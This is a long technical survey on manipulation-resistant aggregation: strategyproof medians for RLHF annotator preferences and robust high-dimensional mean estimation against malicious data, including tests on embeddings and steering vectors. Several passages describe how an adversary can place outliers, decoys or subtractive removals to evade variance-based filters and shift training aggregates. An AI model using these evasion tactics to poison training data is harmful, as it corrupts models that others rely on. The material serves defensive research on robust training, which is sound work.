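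Suppose five people each report how cautious a model should be, from 0 to 100, and their true ideals are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. The mean is 42. The person who wants 60 would have to report 150 to get it, which is off the scale, but can raise the mean to 50 by reporting 100. The others have the same incentive to exaggerate. If all five exaggerate as far as the scale allows, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, and the mean is 40. Nobody can then gain by changing their report, and the result depends only on how many people reported 0 and how many reported 100.

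The median of the true ideals is 30. If the person who wants 60 reports any other number above 30, the median stays at 30, and a report below 30 would lower it. Similarly, the people who want 10 and 20 can't lower the median by changing their reports, and would raise it by reporting a number above 30. The person who wants 30 already has it. No one therefore gains by exaggerating, as Hervé Moulin showed in a 1980 paper on voting.

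The argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has one ideal value and likes a result less the further it is from that value in either direction. Suppose the person at 10 dislikes half-measures and would rather have 60 than 30. This person can raise the median to 60 by reporting 90.

People can also gain by misreporting when their number is even and the rule averages the two middle reports. If two people have ideals of 0 and 1, honest reports give 0.5, but the first person can move the result to 0 by reporting −1. Moulin's remedy adds "phantom" reports that the designer fixes in advance. According to *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026), Moulin proved that medians with phantoms are the only rules based on reported ideals that are strategyproof, are Pareto efficient and treat everyone the same.

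Other robust rules can still reward exaggeration. Dropping the highest and lowest of the five reports gives a trimmed mean of 36.7, but the person who wants 60 can raise it to 46.7 by reporting 90 or more.

### Exaggerating through comparisons

Annotators in RLHF pick answers instead of reporting numbers, but they can still exaggerate. The Bradley–Terry model treats consistency as strength of preference, so someone who would honestly choose A 60% of the time can make their preference look stronger by choosing A every time.

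Annotators can also misreport comparisons that they care less about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this incentive to the Borda count, which the pooled fit follows. Suppose one annotator ranks four answers A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If the first annotator falsely reports preferring C and D to B, B drops to 6 points and A wins.

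*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which pooled RLHF is strategyproof. The conditions are that annotators choose without noise, that their utilities are linear in fixed features, and that the deployed model faces the same pairs as in training and chooses between them with the fitted probabilities. Each vote then affects an annotator's expected welfare as if it counted only towards its own comparison. For example, an annotator who prefers A to B, and B to both C and D, may help A beat B by falsely voting against B, but loses more in the comparisons of B with C and D. The incentive to misreport returns if training pushes the model towards the single highest-scoring answer, as reinforcement learning tends to do.

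### Vectors and collusion

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for people who judge a result by its straight-line distance from their ideal. A person's report in one coordinate affects only that coordinate's median, and the argument for the median of single numbers applies to each coordinate.

Groups can still gain by colluding. In the earlier triangle example, three annotators have ideal weights of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the median (0, 0, 0) is 1 away from each. If the first two both report (0.5, 0.5, 0), that becomes the median, which is 0.71 from each of their ideals and 1.22 from the third annotator's.

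Even when everyone is honest, a strategyproof rule can also choose a point whose total distance to the reports is larger than necessary. Jia builds on earlier work showing that the total for the coordinate-wise median is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, times the smallest possible total. Jia proves that for three or more people, no strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a better worst case. Jia also proves that a strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike, shifts with the data, respects unanimous reports and limits each person's influence must pick a fixed rank, such as the median, along each of a fixed set of perpendicular axes. The geometric median has those four properties but no fixed axes, so it can't be strategyproof.

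### Gains under the geometric median

To measure how much a false report can gain, El-Mhamdi and colleagues define α-strategyproofness. A rule is α-strategyproof if, for any ideal and any reports from the others,

distance from the ideal after an honest report ≤ (1 + α) × distance after any false report.

With α = 0, honesty is always best. In one example for the geometric median, there are three voters. One is at (0, 0), the second has an ideal of (0, 2), and the third is so far to the right that its pull is always horizontal. The median is the point where the three equal pulls cancel, which happens only if they are 120 degrees apart. If the second voter is honest, the median is (0.58, 1), which is 1.15 from that voter's ideal. Reporting (0, 3) moves the median to (0.87, 1.5), which is 1 away. The voter accepts a larger horizontal error in return for a smaller vertical one, and reduces the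 distance to its ideal by a factor of 1.15.

Other arrangements allow larger gains, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed α bounds the gain in all of them. The larger gains come from polarised dimensions, along which the other voters are widely divided. A voter's pull changes direction and resists the median's movement when the median moves sideways relative to the voter, but not when it moves directly towards or away from the voter. Two distant camps therefore strongly resist movement of the median in every direction except along the line between them.

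Suppose a thousand voters form two equal camps in the plane, centred 10 units to the left and right of the origin, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. One more voter can move the median by up to about 1 unit along the line between the camps, but only about 0.01 across it. If this voter's ideal is (1, 0.01), an honest report moves the median to about (0.970, 0.002), which is 0.031 from the ideal. A report almost straight along the line moves it to about (0.998, 0.001), which is 0.010 from the ideal. The voter brings the median about 3.2 times closer by giving up some influence across the line, where it had little anyway.

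The absolute gain is only 0.02 units, in a population whose camps are 20 units apart. Large factors also require an ideal in a very particular place, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues think that strong incentives are unlikely in practice. However, they warn that if many voters shift their reports towards the polarised dimension, the reports become more polarised and the incentive to do so grows.

### Many voters and the skewed geometric median

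A guarantee is possible when there are many voters whose reports come independently from one smooth distribution. Let Λ be the resistance to moving the median in the firmest direction divided by the resistance in the loosest one. (Formally, these are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix of the average distance, taken at the median.) With enough voters, the gain is very unlikely to be noticeably more than a factor of

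(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ).

El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive this formula for two dimensions and a looser limit for more, but Kantorovich's inequality gives the same formula in any number. Their proof for finite numbers of voters requires at least five dimensions, though two are enough to show how the limit behaves:

| Population | Λ | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equally spread in every direction | 1 | 1 |
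| Gaussian, ten times as wide one way | 2.7 | 1.13 |
| Two camps, as above | About 100 | About 5 |

An empty middle therefore matters much more than a wide spread. The limit also rises if a voter cares more about the polarised dimension. The limit with two camps is about 10 for a voter who gives that dimension twice the weight of the other.

The paper also includes a small simulation with 500,000 reports from two-dimensional Gaussians. The simulation gave 5,000 strategic voters the same ideal and searched for the best false report. The gain grew as the Gaussian became more stretched.

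Their proposed remedy is the skewed geometric median, which rescales the space, takes the geometric median and then reverses the rescaling. Write S for the matrix of weights that a voter gives to the dimensions, and H for the second-derivative matrix after this change. The possible gain vanishes in the limit if H is proportional to S². (The printed theorem has S^(1/2), but its own formula and the example that follows it imply S².)

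The right rescaling is not obvious. For the stretched Gaussian and a voter who weights both dimensions equally, stretching the wide axis by a further factor of 1.8 removes the incentive. Making the data round, which might seem the natural choice, raises the limit from 1.13 to about 5. For the two camps, no rescaling of the two axes brings Λ much below 100. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not settle whether a suitable matrix exists in general or how to compute it. Voters who weight the dimensions differently would also need different matrices.

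### One strategic labeller in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who each want to steer the trained model. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the developer wants to maximise the average reward across labellers.

One paper proves that a single strategic labeller can ruin the result of a method that maximises reported welfare. A simplified version of its example has eleven labellers. Answer A gives ten of them a reward of 1 each and the eleventh nothing. Answer B gives the eleventh labeller 0.01 and the others nothing, and it has a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller reports a weight slightly above 10 on that feature, B's reported total exceeds A's. The method then picks B, and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01. The example works only if one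 person can report a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's.

Maximising the worst-off labeller's reward, as MaxMin-RLHF does, is also open to manipulation. Suppose A gives two labellers 0.5 each, and B gives them 0.75 and 0.375. The method picks A, but it picks B if the first labeller pretends that A is worthless.

Full strategyproofness can reduce welfare just as much. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof deterministic rule is a dictatorship, which always follows the same person. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any such vote into an RLHF problem by giving each answer its own feature. Suppose each of k labellers has a different favourite worth 1 to them, all of them value one shared second choice at almost 1, and everything else is worth almost nothing. The second choice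 gives a total welfare of almost k, but a dictator's favourite gives about 1. In the worst case, a strategyproof method therefore achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, even if it chooses the dictator at random.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

The medians discussed earlier avoid this theorem because they restrict which preferences people can have. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a restriction of their own to design the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable. It has five steps:

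1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each labeller's comparisons.
2. Around each labeller's fitted weights, draw a confidence set of weights that the data can't rule out.
3. Pick one weight vector from each set and take their coordinate-wise median. Do this for every possible combination, which gives a set of medians.
4. For each policy, find its expected reward under the least favourable median in the set.
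5. Choose the policy for which this worst case is best.

Suppose three labellers' weights on a single feature lie in the ranges 0.2 to 0.6, −0.1 to 0.3, and −0.9 to −0.5. The median could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. If the policy can set the feature anywhere from −1 to 1, the algorithm sets it to 0, because any other value might lower the reward. With more data, the range of possible medians might narrow to 0.05 to 0.15. The algorithm would then choose 1, and the third labeller couldn't prevent this by exaggerating their dislike of the feature.

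If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, it would be strategyproof. With estimated weights, an honest labeller's confidence set may include weights of the wrong sign, so exaggeration can help. With n comparisons per labeller, d features and a failure probability of δ, the gain from misreporting is at most of order

κ√((d + ln(k/δ))/n).

The factor κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons reveal little about the features of some possible policy. It covers every policy because a false report might lead to any of them. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

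√(d ln(k/δ)/k) + k κ*√((d + ln(k/δ))/n),

where κ* is the corresponding factor for the best policy alone, taken for the labeller whose data cover it worst. The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and the second from estimating the weights.

These bounds are weak at realistic sizes, though the algorithm may do much better than its bounds. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the κ factors, with 15 features it would take 1,500 labellers to bring the first term down to 0.1, and the second term would then require about 3.4 billion comparisons from each of them.

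The proof of the first term also relies on an assumption missing from the theorem's statement, that the median of the labellers' weights approaches their mean as k grows. This is false for skewed populations. If the leads in the earlier 70–30 case were weights on one feature, using the median would set that feature to 1, for an average reward of −0.2. Setting it to −1 would give +0.2, and adding labellers doesn't remove this difference.

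#### The hyperrectangle assumption

Both bounds assume that the average feature values policies can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box with sides parallel to the axes, so a policy can set each feature independently. The best policy then depends only on the signs of the median weights, and a labeller can't gain by reporting the wrong sign.

Language models generally can't choose each feature of a reply independently. A reply can't be both as short and as complete as possible, and the entries of a learned representation usually vary together. The Kullback–Leibler penalty creates further trade-offs, since changing one feature leaves less room to change another.

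Such trade-offs can restore the incentive to lie. Suppose the feature values must lie within a circle of radius 1, and three labellers have weights of (1, 1), (0.5, 0.2) and (4, 0.2). The median is (1, 0.2), and the best policy for it gives the first labeller a reward of 1.18. If that labeller instead understates the first weight and reports (0.5, 1), the median becomes (0.5, 0.2). The best policy then has slightly less of the first feature and more of the second, which raises the labeller's reward to 1.30.

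### Work since 2025

The case for strategyproof training is still theoretical. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, and the 2026 work discussed here doesn't test whether real annotators misreport to steer a language model, or whether a median would stop them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the hyperrectangle assumption by holding a separate vote on each pair of answers that the deployed model will face. Each vote counts only which answer a person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. Any rule under which an extra vote for an answer never hurts that answer is then exactly strategyproof. One such rule, a random dictatorship, follows a randomly chosen person on each pair. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match this rule's expected effect on everyone's welfare, at least in the limit. But they assume that each person's preferences are known, whereas Kleine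 Buening and colleagues estimate them from noisy labels.

A random dictatorship can still lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people strongly prefer one option and most slightly prefer another. To measure this loss in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted linear preferences to human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, with 2,387 annotators in the last dataset. The loss was limited in all four. On the language model data, random dictatorship left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but so did ordinary RLHF and maximising average welfare. These comparisons assume that the recorded choices were honest.

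Some annotators are now language models, which might also vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 600 voting problems for which every false report that would benefit the voter is known. The benchmark tests voting under common election rules, not the labelling of training data.

Developers could also use payments to encourage honest reporting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment rules for combining reward models, and peer-prediction schemes that reward truthful opinions when nobody can check the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their method to work without payments, which they consider impractical in many cases.

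## Why medians lose accuracy in many dimensions, and what spectral filters do

Although the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median have a breakdown point of 1/2, both can be further from the truth than the mean, and their errors grow with the number of dimensions. Algorithms from 2016 onwards avoid this growth, but they need a lot of data and inliers that resemble one another.

### Ten per cent of outliers in 500 dimensions

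Suppose the inliers come from a Gaussian distribution in 500 dimensions, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. An inlier's squared distance from the mean is the sum of 500 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so its distance is about √500, or 22.4. About 95% of inliers lie in a thin shell between 21 and 23.7 from the mean.

An adversary now places outliers at one point on this shell until they make up 10% of the data. The outliers are as far from the centre as the inliers are. They are also about 31.6 from a typical inlier, the same as the typical distance between two inliers. A check for identical points would find them, but the adversary could avoid this by scattering them a little. We assume for now that there is enough data to ignore random error.

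The mean moves a tenth of the way to the outliers, which is 0.1√500, or 2.24.

At the geometric median, the equal pulls of all the points cancel. If it has moved a distance t towards the outliers, they pull it onwards with their full force. The inliers' pulls point mostly sideways and cancel one another. Only a share t/√(500 + t²) of an average inlier's pull points back, so

0.9t/√(500 + t²) = 0.1.

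This gives t² = 500/80 and t = 2.5, or 0.112√d for d dimensions.

For the coordinate-wise median, suppose the outliers are displaced equally in every coordinate, so that each of their coordinates is 1. In each coordinate, the outliers make up 10% of the values and all lie above the median, which moves it by 0.14, as calculated for single numbers. Over 500 coordinates, these shifts give a total error of 0.14√500, or 3.1. If the outliers are displaced in a random direction, the error is about 3.0. If they are displaced along one axis, only one coordinate of the median moves and the error is 0.14.

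Both medians therefore have larger errors than the mean here, except in that last case. When the outliers are on the shell and evenly displaced, all three errors grow in proportion to √d. LLaMA 7B's representation has 4,096 entries, so the errors would be 6.4 for the mean, 7.2 for the geometric median and 8.9 for the coordinate-wise median.

This is consistent with a breakdown point of 1/2, which guarantees only that the error is bounded. The geometric median is more accurate than the mean when the outliers are more than 25 from the centre. But hardly any inliers are that far out, so a simple distance check would find such outliers without a median.

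Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, prove that the geometric median's error can grow like η√d even with unlimited data, where η is the contamination fraction and d is the number of dimensions. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, point out that estimating each coordinate separately has the same problem, because errors of order η in each of the d coordinates add up to η√d.

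The error of Tukey's median doesn't grow with the dimension in this way. Any cut through the true mean leaves at least half of the inliers, or 45% of the data, on each side. If a location is at distance t from the mean, a cut through it perpendicular to the line between them leaves at most 0.9Φ(−t) + 0.1 of the data on the far side. Tukey's median is the deepest location, so it must also have at least 45% of the data on each side of any cut through it, and t can't exceed 0.28 in any number of dimensions. But the median would take far too long to compute in 500 dimensions.

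### Outliers that move the mean raise the variance

The two 2016 papers found fast algorithms independently, and both start from the same observation. Outliers on the shell look harmless one at a time, but to move the mean they must lie in a common direction, and this raises the variance in that direction. The variance of the whole dataset along any direction is

(1−η) × inlier variance + η × outlier variance + η(1−η)g²,

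where g is the distance between the inliers' mean and the outliers' mean along that direction. In the 500-dimensional example this comes to 0.9 + 0 + 0.09 × 500, or 45.9, when clean data would have a variance of 1.

The formula also works in reverse. Outliers that move the mean by s must have their own mean s/η away from the inliers' mean. If the variance is at most λ in every direction, then

s ≤ √(η(λ/(1−η) − 1)).

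The largest eigenvalue λ of the covariance matrix is the greatest variance in any direction, and its eigenvector is that direction. If a fraction η = 0.1 of the data are outliers and λ = 1.69, the outliers can have moved the mean by at most 0.30. A developer can therefore check the mean without identifying any outliers.

The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues turns this check into an algorithm:

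1. Delete points that are too far from the rest to be inliers.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction with the greatest variance.
4. If this variance is below a threshold slightly above 1, return the mean.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian would put there, and delete those points.
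6. Go back to step 2.

In the example, the outliers lie 20 standard deviations from the mean along the direction found in step 3. A Gaussian would have almost no points that far out, so the filter deletes all the outliers in one round and then returns the inliers' mean. On other data it may also delete some inliers, but it deletes points only where the tail is several times heavier than a Gaussian's, so most of the deleted points are outliers.

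The threshold has to be above 1 because of random error and because an adversary may remove inliers as well as add outliers. Suppose the adversary removes the most extreme tenth of the inliers along some direction, half from each end. The remaining inliers contribute only 0.56 to the variance in that direction. The adversary can then add the same number of outliers on one side, about 2.2 from the inliers' mean. This moves the overall mean by 0.22 but brings the variance back to 1, so the variance check can't detect the shift.

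An adversary can also use some outliers as decoys. Lai and colleagues point out that a few outliers placed far from the mean on opposite sides create a direction of high variance without moving the mean, while the remaining outliers shift the mean in another direction. The filter removes the decoys first and finds the others in a later round. If the outliers lie in many perpendicular directions, the filter may need about d rounds.

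#### Halving the space

Lai and colleagues' algorithm handles corrupted points by splitting the space. It reduces the weight of distant points, computes the covariance matrix and sorts the directions by variance. It takes a weighted mean in the half of the directions with the least variance, then repeats the procedure in the other half until one dimension remains, where it takes the ordinary median.

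In the 500-dimensional example, outliers no further out than √500 can add at most 0.1 × 500, or 50, to the sum of the variances in all directions. The 250 directions with the least variance can therefore have an excess of at most 50/250, or 0.2, each. By the variance formula, the mean is then off by at most 0.15 within that half. About eight halvings reach a single dimension. The errors are perpendicular to one another, so their squares add, and the total is about 0.4 instead of eight times 0.15. This is why the algorithm's error grows like η√(log d). (These numbers assume unlimited data and perfect removal of anything outside the shell.)

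### Quantum entropy scoring

The filter looks at one direction per round. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, consider all directions at once. Their method gives each point x the score

(x − x̄)ᵀU(x − x̄), with U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ),

where x̄ is the mean, Σ is the covariance matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. U assigns a weight to every direction, with more weight where the variance is greater, and the weights add up to 1. With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the single direction of greatest variance. The name comes from a measure of how evenly U spreads its weight, which physicists use for quantum states.

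Suppose outliers raise the variance to 30 in one direction and 28 in a second, while the other 498 directions have a variance of 1. Dong and colleagues' practical version divides Σ by its largest eigenvalue and sets α = 4. This gives the first direction a weight of 0.082, the second 0.063, and each of the others 0.0017. An outlier 20 units out in the second direction then scores about 25, compared with about 1 for a typical inlier. The original filter would miss this outlier in its first round because it would score points only along the first direction.

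In theory, a filter with these scores needs only about (log d)² rounds, so its running time is close to the time needed to read the data. Dong and colleagues tested the scores on synthetic data in 128 dimensions with 20% outliers. Scores with α = 4 separated outliers from inliers better than distance alone or the top direction alone, and their advantage over the top direction grew as the outliers spread over more directions.

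Both kinds of filter treat large variance as a sign of outliers, so they work badly if the inliers vary much more in some directions than in others. The usual remedy is to rescale the data until the inliers have similar variance in every direction. Dong and colleagues estimate the rescaling from a separate clean dataset, which a developer may not have.

### The Lee–Valiant estimator

Jasper Lee and Paul Valiant's 2022 estimator has a different purpose. Like median of means for single numbers, it is meant for heavy-tailed data, but in very many dimensions. The plain mean has a weak guarantee on such data. If we know only the covariance Σ, the mean of n points has an error of at most order √(tr Σ/(δn)) with probability 1−δ, according to *A Fast Spectral Algorithm for Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates* (2019). A sub-Gaussian estimator achieves what the mean would achieve on Gaussian data,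 which is of order

√(tr Σ/n) + √(‖Σ‖ ln(1/δ)/n),

where ‖Σ‖ is the greatest variance in any direction. For 500 points in 500 dimensions with variance 1 everywhere and δ = 0.001, the two guarantees are 31.6 and 1.1, ignoring constants.

The Lee–Valiant estimator roughly estimates the mean from part of the data, measures how far the other points are from this estimate, and reduces the influence of the most distant ones. Anderson and Phillips use a simplified version that discards the most distant points and averages the rest.

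Discarding the points farthest from a rough estimate fails when the outliers lie on the shell. If the rough estimate is the plain mean, it lies 2.24 from the true mean, in the direction of the outliers. The outliers are then 20.1 away from it, while a typical inlier is 22.5 away, so the most distant tenth of the data consists entirely of inliers. Discarding them raises the outliers' share from 1/10 to 1/9 and the error from 2.24 to about 2.5.

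### Error bounds and sample sizes

The next table gives the order of the error that contamination causes when the inliers have variance 1, or at most 1, in every direction. The last column sets η = 0.1 and d = 500 and ignores constants, so it is useful only for rough comparisons.

| Method | Inliers | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tukey's median | Gaussian | η | 0.10 |
| Filter, quantum entropy scoring | Gaussian | η√(ln(1/η)) | 0.15 |
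| Halving the space | Gaussian | η√(ln d) | 0.25 |
| Filter, quantum entropy scoring | Only the variance limit is known | √η | 0.32 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | Gaussian | η√d | 2.24 |

As with single numbers, errors of order η for Gaussian inliers and √η under a variance limit are unavoidable. Researchers suspect that fast algorithms also can't avoid the extra factor √(ln(1/η)). Dong and colleagues cite evidence for this, but it covers a broad class of algorithms rather than all of them.

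Random error adds to all these figures. The mean of n clean points is about √(d/n) from the true mean. Reducing this error to η takes d/η² points, which is 50,000 in the example and 41 million for 4,096 dimensions and 1% contamination. The guarantee of Diakonikolas and colleagues requires about this many points, up to logarithmic factors. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, the random error is 1, so a bound of 0.15 on the error from contamination would hardly matter.

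### Tests with as few points as dimensions

Anderson and Phillips tested whether filters still help when data are this scarce. In their standard setting, they drew 500 points in 500 dimensions, 10% of them outliers, and averaged the errors over five runs. They also varied the number of points from 20 to 5,020, the dimensions from 20 to 1,020 and the contamination from 0 to 45%. The main type of outlier was a tight cluster centred √d away in a random direction, much as in the worked example. They told the algorithms the true contamination fraction, which a developer wouldn't know, but the best algorithms also did well when given too high a figure.

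These are the errors on a simple corrupted Gaussian in 500 dimensions, with running times for 500 points:

| Method | 500 points | 200 points | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 |
| Original filter | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.5 |
| Corrected filter | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 |
| Original quantum entropy scoring | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.7 |
| Corrected quantum entropy scoring | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 |
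| Halving the space | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
| Gradient descent on the points' weights | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |

The mean's error fits the earlier calculation, since a shift of 2.24 and a random error of about 0.95 combine to 2.43. If the inliers were known, averaging only those would give an expected error of √(500/450), or 1.05. With 200 points, it would be 1.67. The corrected methods essentially reach this limit.

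#### Why the original filters failed

The original filters did far worse than the mean because their threshold ignores random error. The filter's code, released with *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), stops when the greatest variance is below 1 + 3η ln(1/η), which is 1.69 at 10% contamination. Anderson and Phillips use the same threshold for quantum entropy scoring. With n points, however, some direction will have a large sample variance by chance. For clean Gaussian data the greatest variance is about

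(1 + √(d/n))²,

or 4 when n = d. The filter therefore finds excess variance in perfectly good data and deletes points. This makes n smaller and the greatest variance larger, so it goes on deleting until hardly anything is left. An average of k inliers has an error of about √(500/k). By that measure, the original filter's 13.49 is as accurate as an average of about three points, and the 20.81 of quantum entropy scoring is barely better than a single point.

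Anderson and Phillips replace the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²,

which is 6.0 for 500 points in 500 dimensions. Clean data almost never exceed it, whereas the outliers in the worked example produce a variance of about 46. A more careful adversary could stay below 6, but by the formula for s the mean would then move by at most about 0.75, which is less than the random error. The old threshold starts to make sense only when (1 + √(d/n))² falls below 1.69, which takes about 5,500 points in 500 dimensions.

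The threshold also depends on the units of the data. When the inliers' variance is unknown, Anderson and Phillips first divide the data by an estimate of their average spread. If this estimate is too low, the inliers fail the check again and the filter keeps deleting them. They therefore preferred the ordinary estimate, which outliers inflate, to a robust one that was often too low.

#### The other rules

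As the worked example predicts, the coordinate-wise median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the geometric median and the simplified Lee–Valiant estimator did about as badly as the mean against the cluster on the shell, or worse at high contamination, and more data didn't help.

Median of means with ten blocks did surprisingly well, nearly matching the filters when there was plenty of data, though it deteriorated faster as contamination rose. With a random split, each block would contain about 10% outliers and its mean would shift by about 2.2, so the median of the block means should be no better than the plain mean. It may have done better because the outliers were grouped together in the dataset and the blocks were consecutive stretches of it. All the outliers would then fall into one or two of the ten blocks, which would have little effect on the median. If so, shuffling the data would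 eliminate the advantage.

#### Where nothing beats the mean

No method noticeably beat the mean on clean Gaussian data. Most matched it, while the coordinate-wise median and median of means did slightly worse.

No estimator beat the mean under subtractive contamination either, where Anderson and Phillips removed the most extreme 10% of points in one direction. This moves the mean by about 0.2, whatever the number of dimensions. It also lowers the variance in that direction to about 0.71, so a filter that deletes points to reduce excess variance has nothing to delete. The best filters nearly matched the mean, and the coordinate-wise median and median of means were clearly worse.

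When inliers are heavy-tailed, their own mean is a poor estimator even without outliers, and robust methods can do better. On a multivariate t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the corrected filter, quantum entropy scoring, halving and gradient descent all consistently beat the inliers' mean, especially with few points or many dimensions.

### When the inliers differ from one another

The filters became less reliable when the inliers formed three equal clusters, centred on the vectors whose entries are all 1, all 0 and all −1. In 500 dimensions, the inliers alone have a variance of 334 along the line through the three centres. A filter designed for a variance near 1 therefore starts deleting valid points. Quantum entropy scoring had irregular regions of high error, and the corrected filter, halving and gradient descent became less accurate as contamination rose. Anderson and Phillips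 suspect that the algorithms sometimes removed an entire inlier cluster.

A better algorithm can't solve this in general. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, prove a lower bound for N users who each submit a vector of length at most Δ, when f of the users are malicious. Take ten annotators, one of them malicious. Nine report −Δ along some direction and one reports +Δ. If the odd one out is malicious, the honest mean is −Δ. If the malicious annotator is one of the nine, the honest mean is (−8Δ + Δ)/9, or −0.78Δ. The reports are the same in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer, and the best compromise is off by Δ/9 either way. In general, no rule can guarantee an error below

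fΔ/(N − f).

For 10% malicious users and Δ = √500, this is 2.5, about the same as the geometric median's error in the worked example. If we discard any vector longer than Δ, the plain mean is off by at most 2Δf/N, or 4.5. If we know only the maximum length of the honest vectors, no rule can have a guarantee more than 1.8 times better than the mean's.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has 10¹² parameters, the squared error can't be guaranteed to stay below about 10⁶. They argue that training a secure model is unlikely to be easier than estimating a mean, and that accuracy and security therefore conflict.

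The size of that number comes from assuming that the honest vectors can be as long as √d, which is a million here. The error is about 1,000, or 0.1% of that length, and the bound relative to Δ doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. But 0.1% is an average over the whole vector, and a malicious user can choose the direction of the error. The theorem also doesn't establish how much an error of this size would change a trained model's behaviour.

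The lower bound and the filters' guarantees are compatible because they assume different things about the inliers. If the lone dissenter is honest, a ninth of the honest annotators sit 2Δ from the rest, and with Δ = √500, the honest variance along that line is about 198. A distant honest minority like this violates the condition that filters need, which Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) call stability in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*. Stability means that removing any small share of the inliers does not change their mean or variance much in any direction.

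If the inliers' standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, filters still guarantee an error of order σ√η, with a required sample size of order d ln d/η according to Li and colleagues. With a variance of 198, σ is 14 and σ√η is 4.4, hardly better than the mean's error of 4.5. The filters therefore work better when people's differences are spread thinly over many directions, because σ is then small. Political or cultural camps could concentrate the differences in a few directions and make σ large.

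All of these results also assume that a vector is either entirely good or entirely bad. In *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2021) instead let the adversary choose individual entries. If a random 1% of the entries in 500-dimensional vectors are wrong, more than 99% of the vectors contain at least one wrong entry, so deleting every affected vector would leave almost no data. Liu and colleagues prove that when an adversary may change a share ρ of the values in each coordinate of Gaussian data, every method has a worst-case error of at least order ρ√d. They also find that correlations between coordinates can help, because a clean entry may reveal what a corrupted one should have been. When the coordinates are independent, clean entries give no such information, and the coordinate-wise median, which had the largest error in the worked example,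 is within a constant factor of the best possible.

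## Tests on embeddings and activation steering

The guarantees for spectral filters require data with similar variance in every direction and, at 10% contamination, about a hundred points per dimension. The vectors inside a language model usually meet neither condition. Researchers have still tested filters and simpler rules on them, and the method that worked best on word embeddings barely improved steering vectors.

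### How learned representations depart from the theory

Suppose a developer has 800 activation vectors with 4,096 entries each, a common size in models with 7 billion parameters. At 10% contamination, the theory requires about 410,000 vectors. If every direction has a variance of 1, the mean of the 800 is off by about 2.3 in total but by only 0.035 along any given direction, because the random error spreads over all 4,096. Outliers that shift the mean in one direction are more dangerous. The corrected threshold that Anderson and Phillips use for suspicious variance is about 13 for data of this size. A tight cluster containing a tenth of the data can stay below that threshold and still move the mean by 0.8 in the cluster's direction, over 20 times the random error in that direction.

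Distances also become less informative in so many dimensions. For Gaussian data of this kind, distances from the centre average 64, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The geometric median therefore gives the points nearly equal weights and nearly coincides with the mean.

Real activations have less evenly spread variance than this. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured last-layer activations in eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the dimension with the most variance held about 9% of the total (range 1% to 17%), and the top five held about 19%. In 4,096 dimensions with an average variance of 1, a 9% share is a variance of about 370. Distances from the centre then vary almost six times as much as on even data, and nearly all of that variation comes from one coordinate. A rule that removes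 distant points would mostly remove points with extreme values in that coordinate. The coordinate-wise median avoids this problem because it is computed separately for each coordinate.

The imbalance is even greater in the middle layers, where developers often steer. Chakraborty and colleagues found that essentially all the variance there lies in one direction. But they pooled every token of each text, whereas a steering dataset normally has one vector per answer, so the variance in a steering dataset may be less concentrated.

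Rescaling every direction to the same variance would help, but the covariance matrix is unknown and has over 8 million distinct entries in 4,096 dimensions. Dividing by the average spread, as Anderson and Phillips do, preserves the relative differences in variance between directions. A filter designed for a variance near 1 still treats a direction with 370 times the average variance as strong evidence of outliers.

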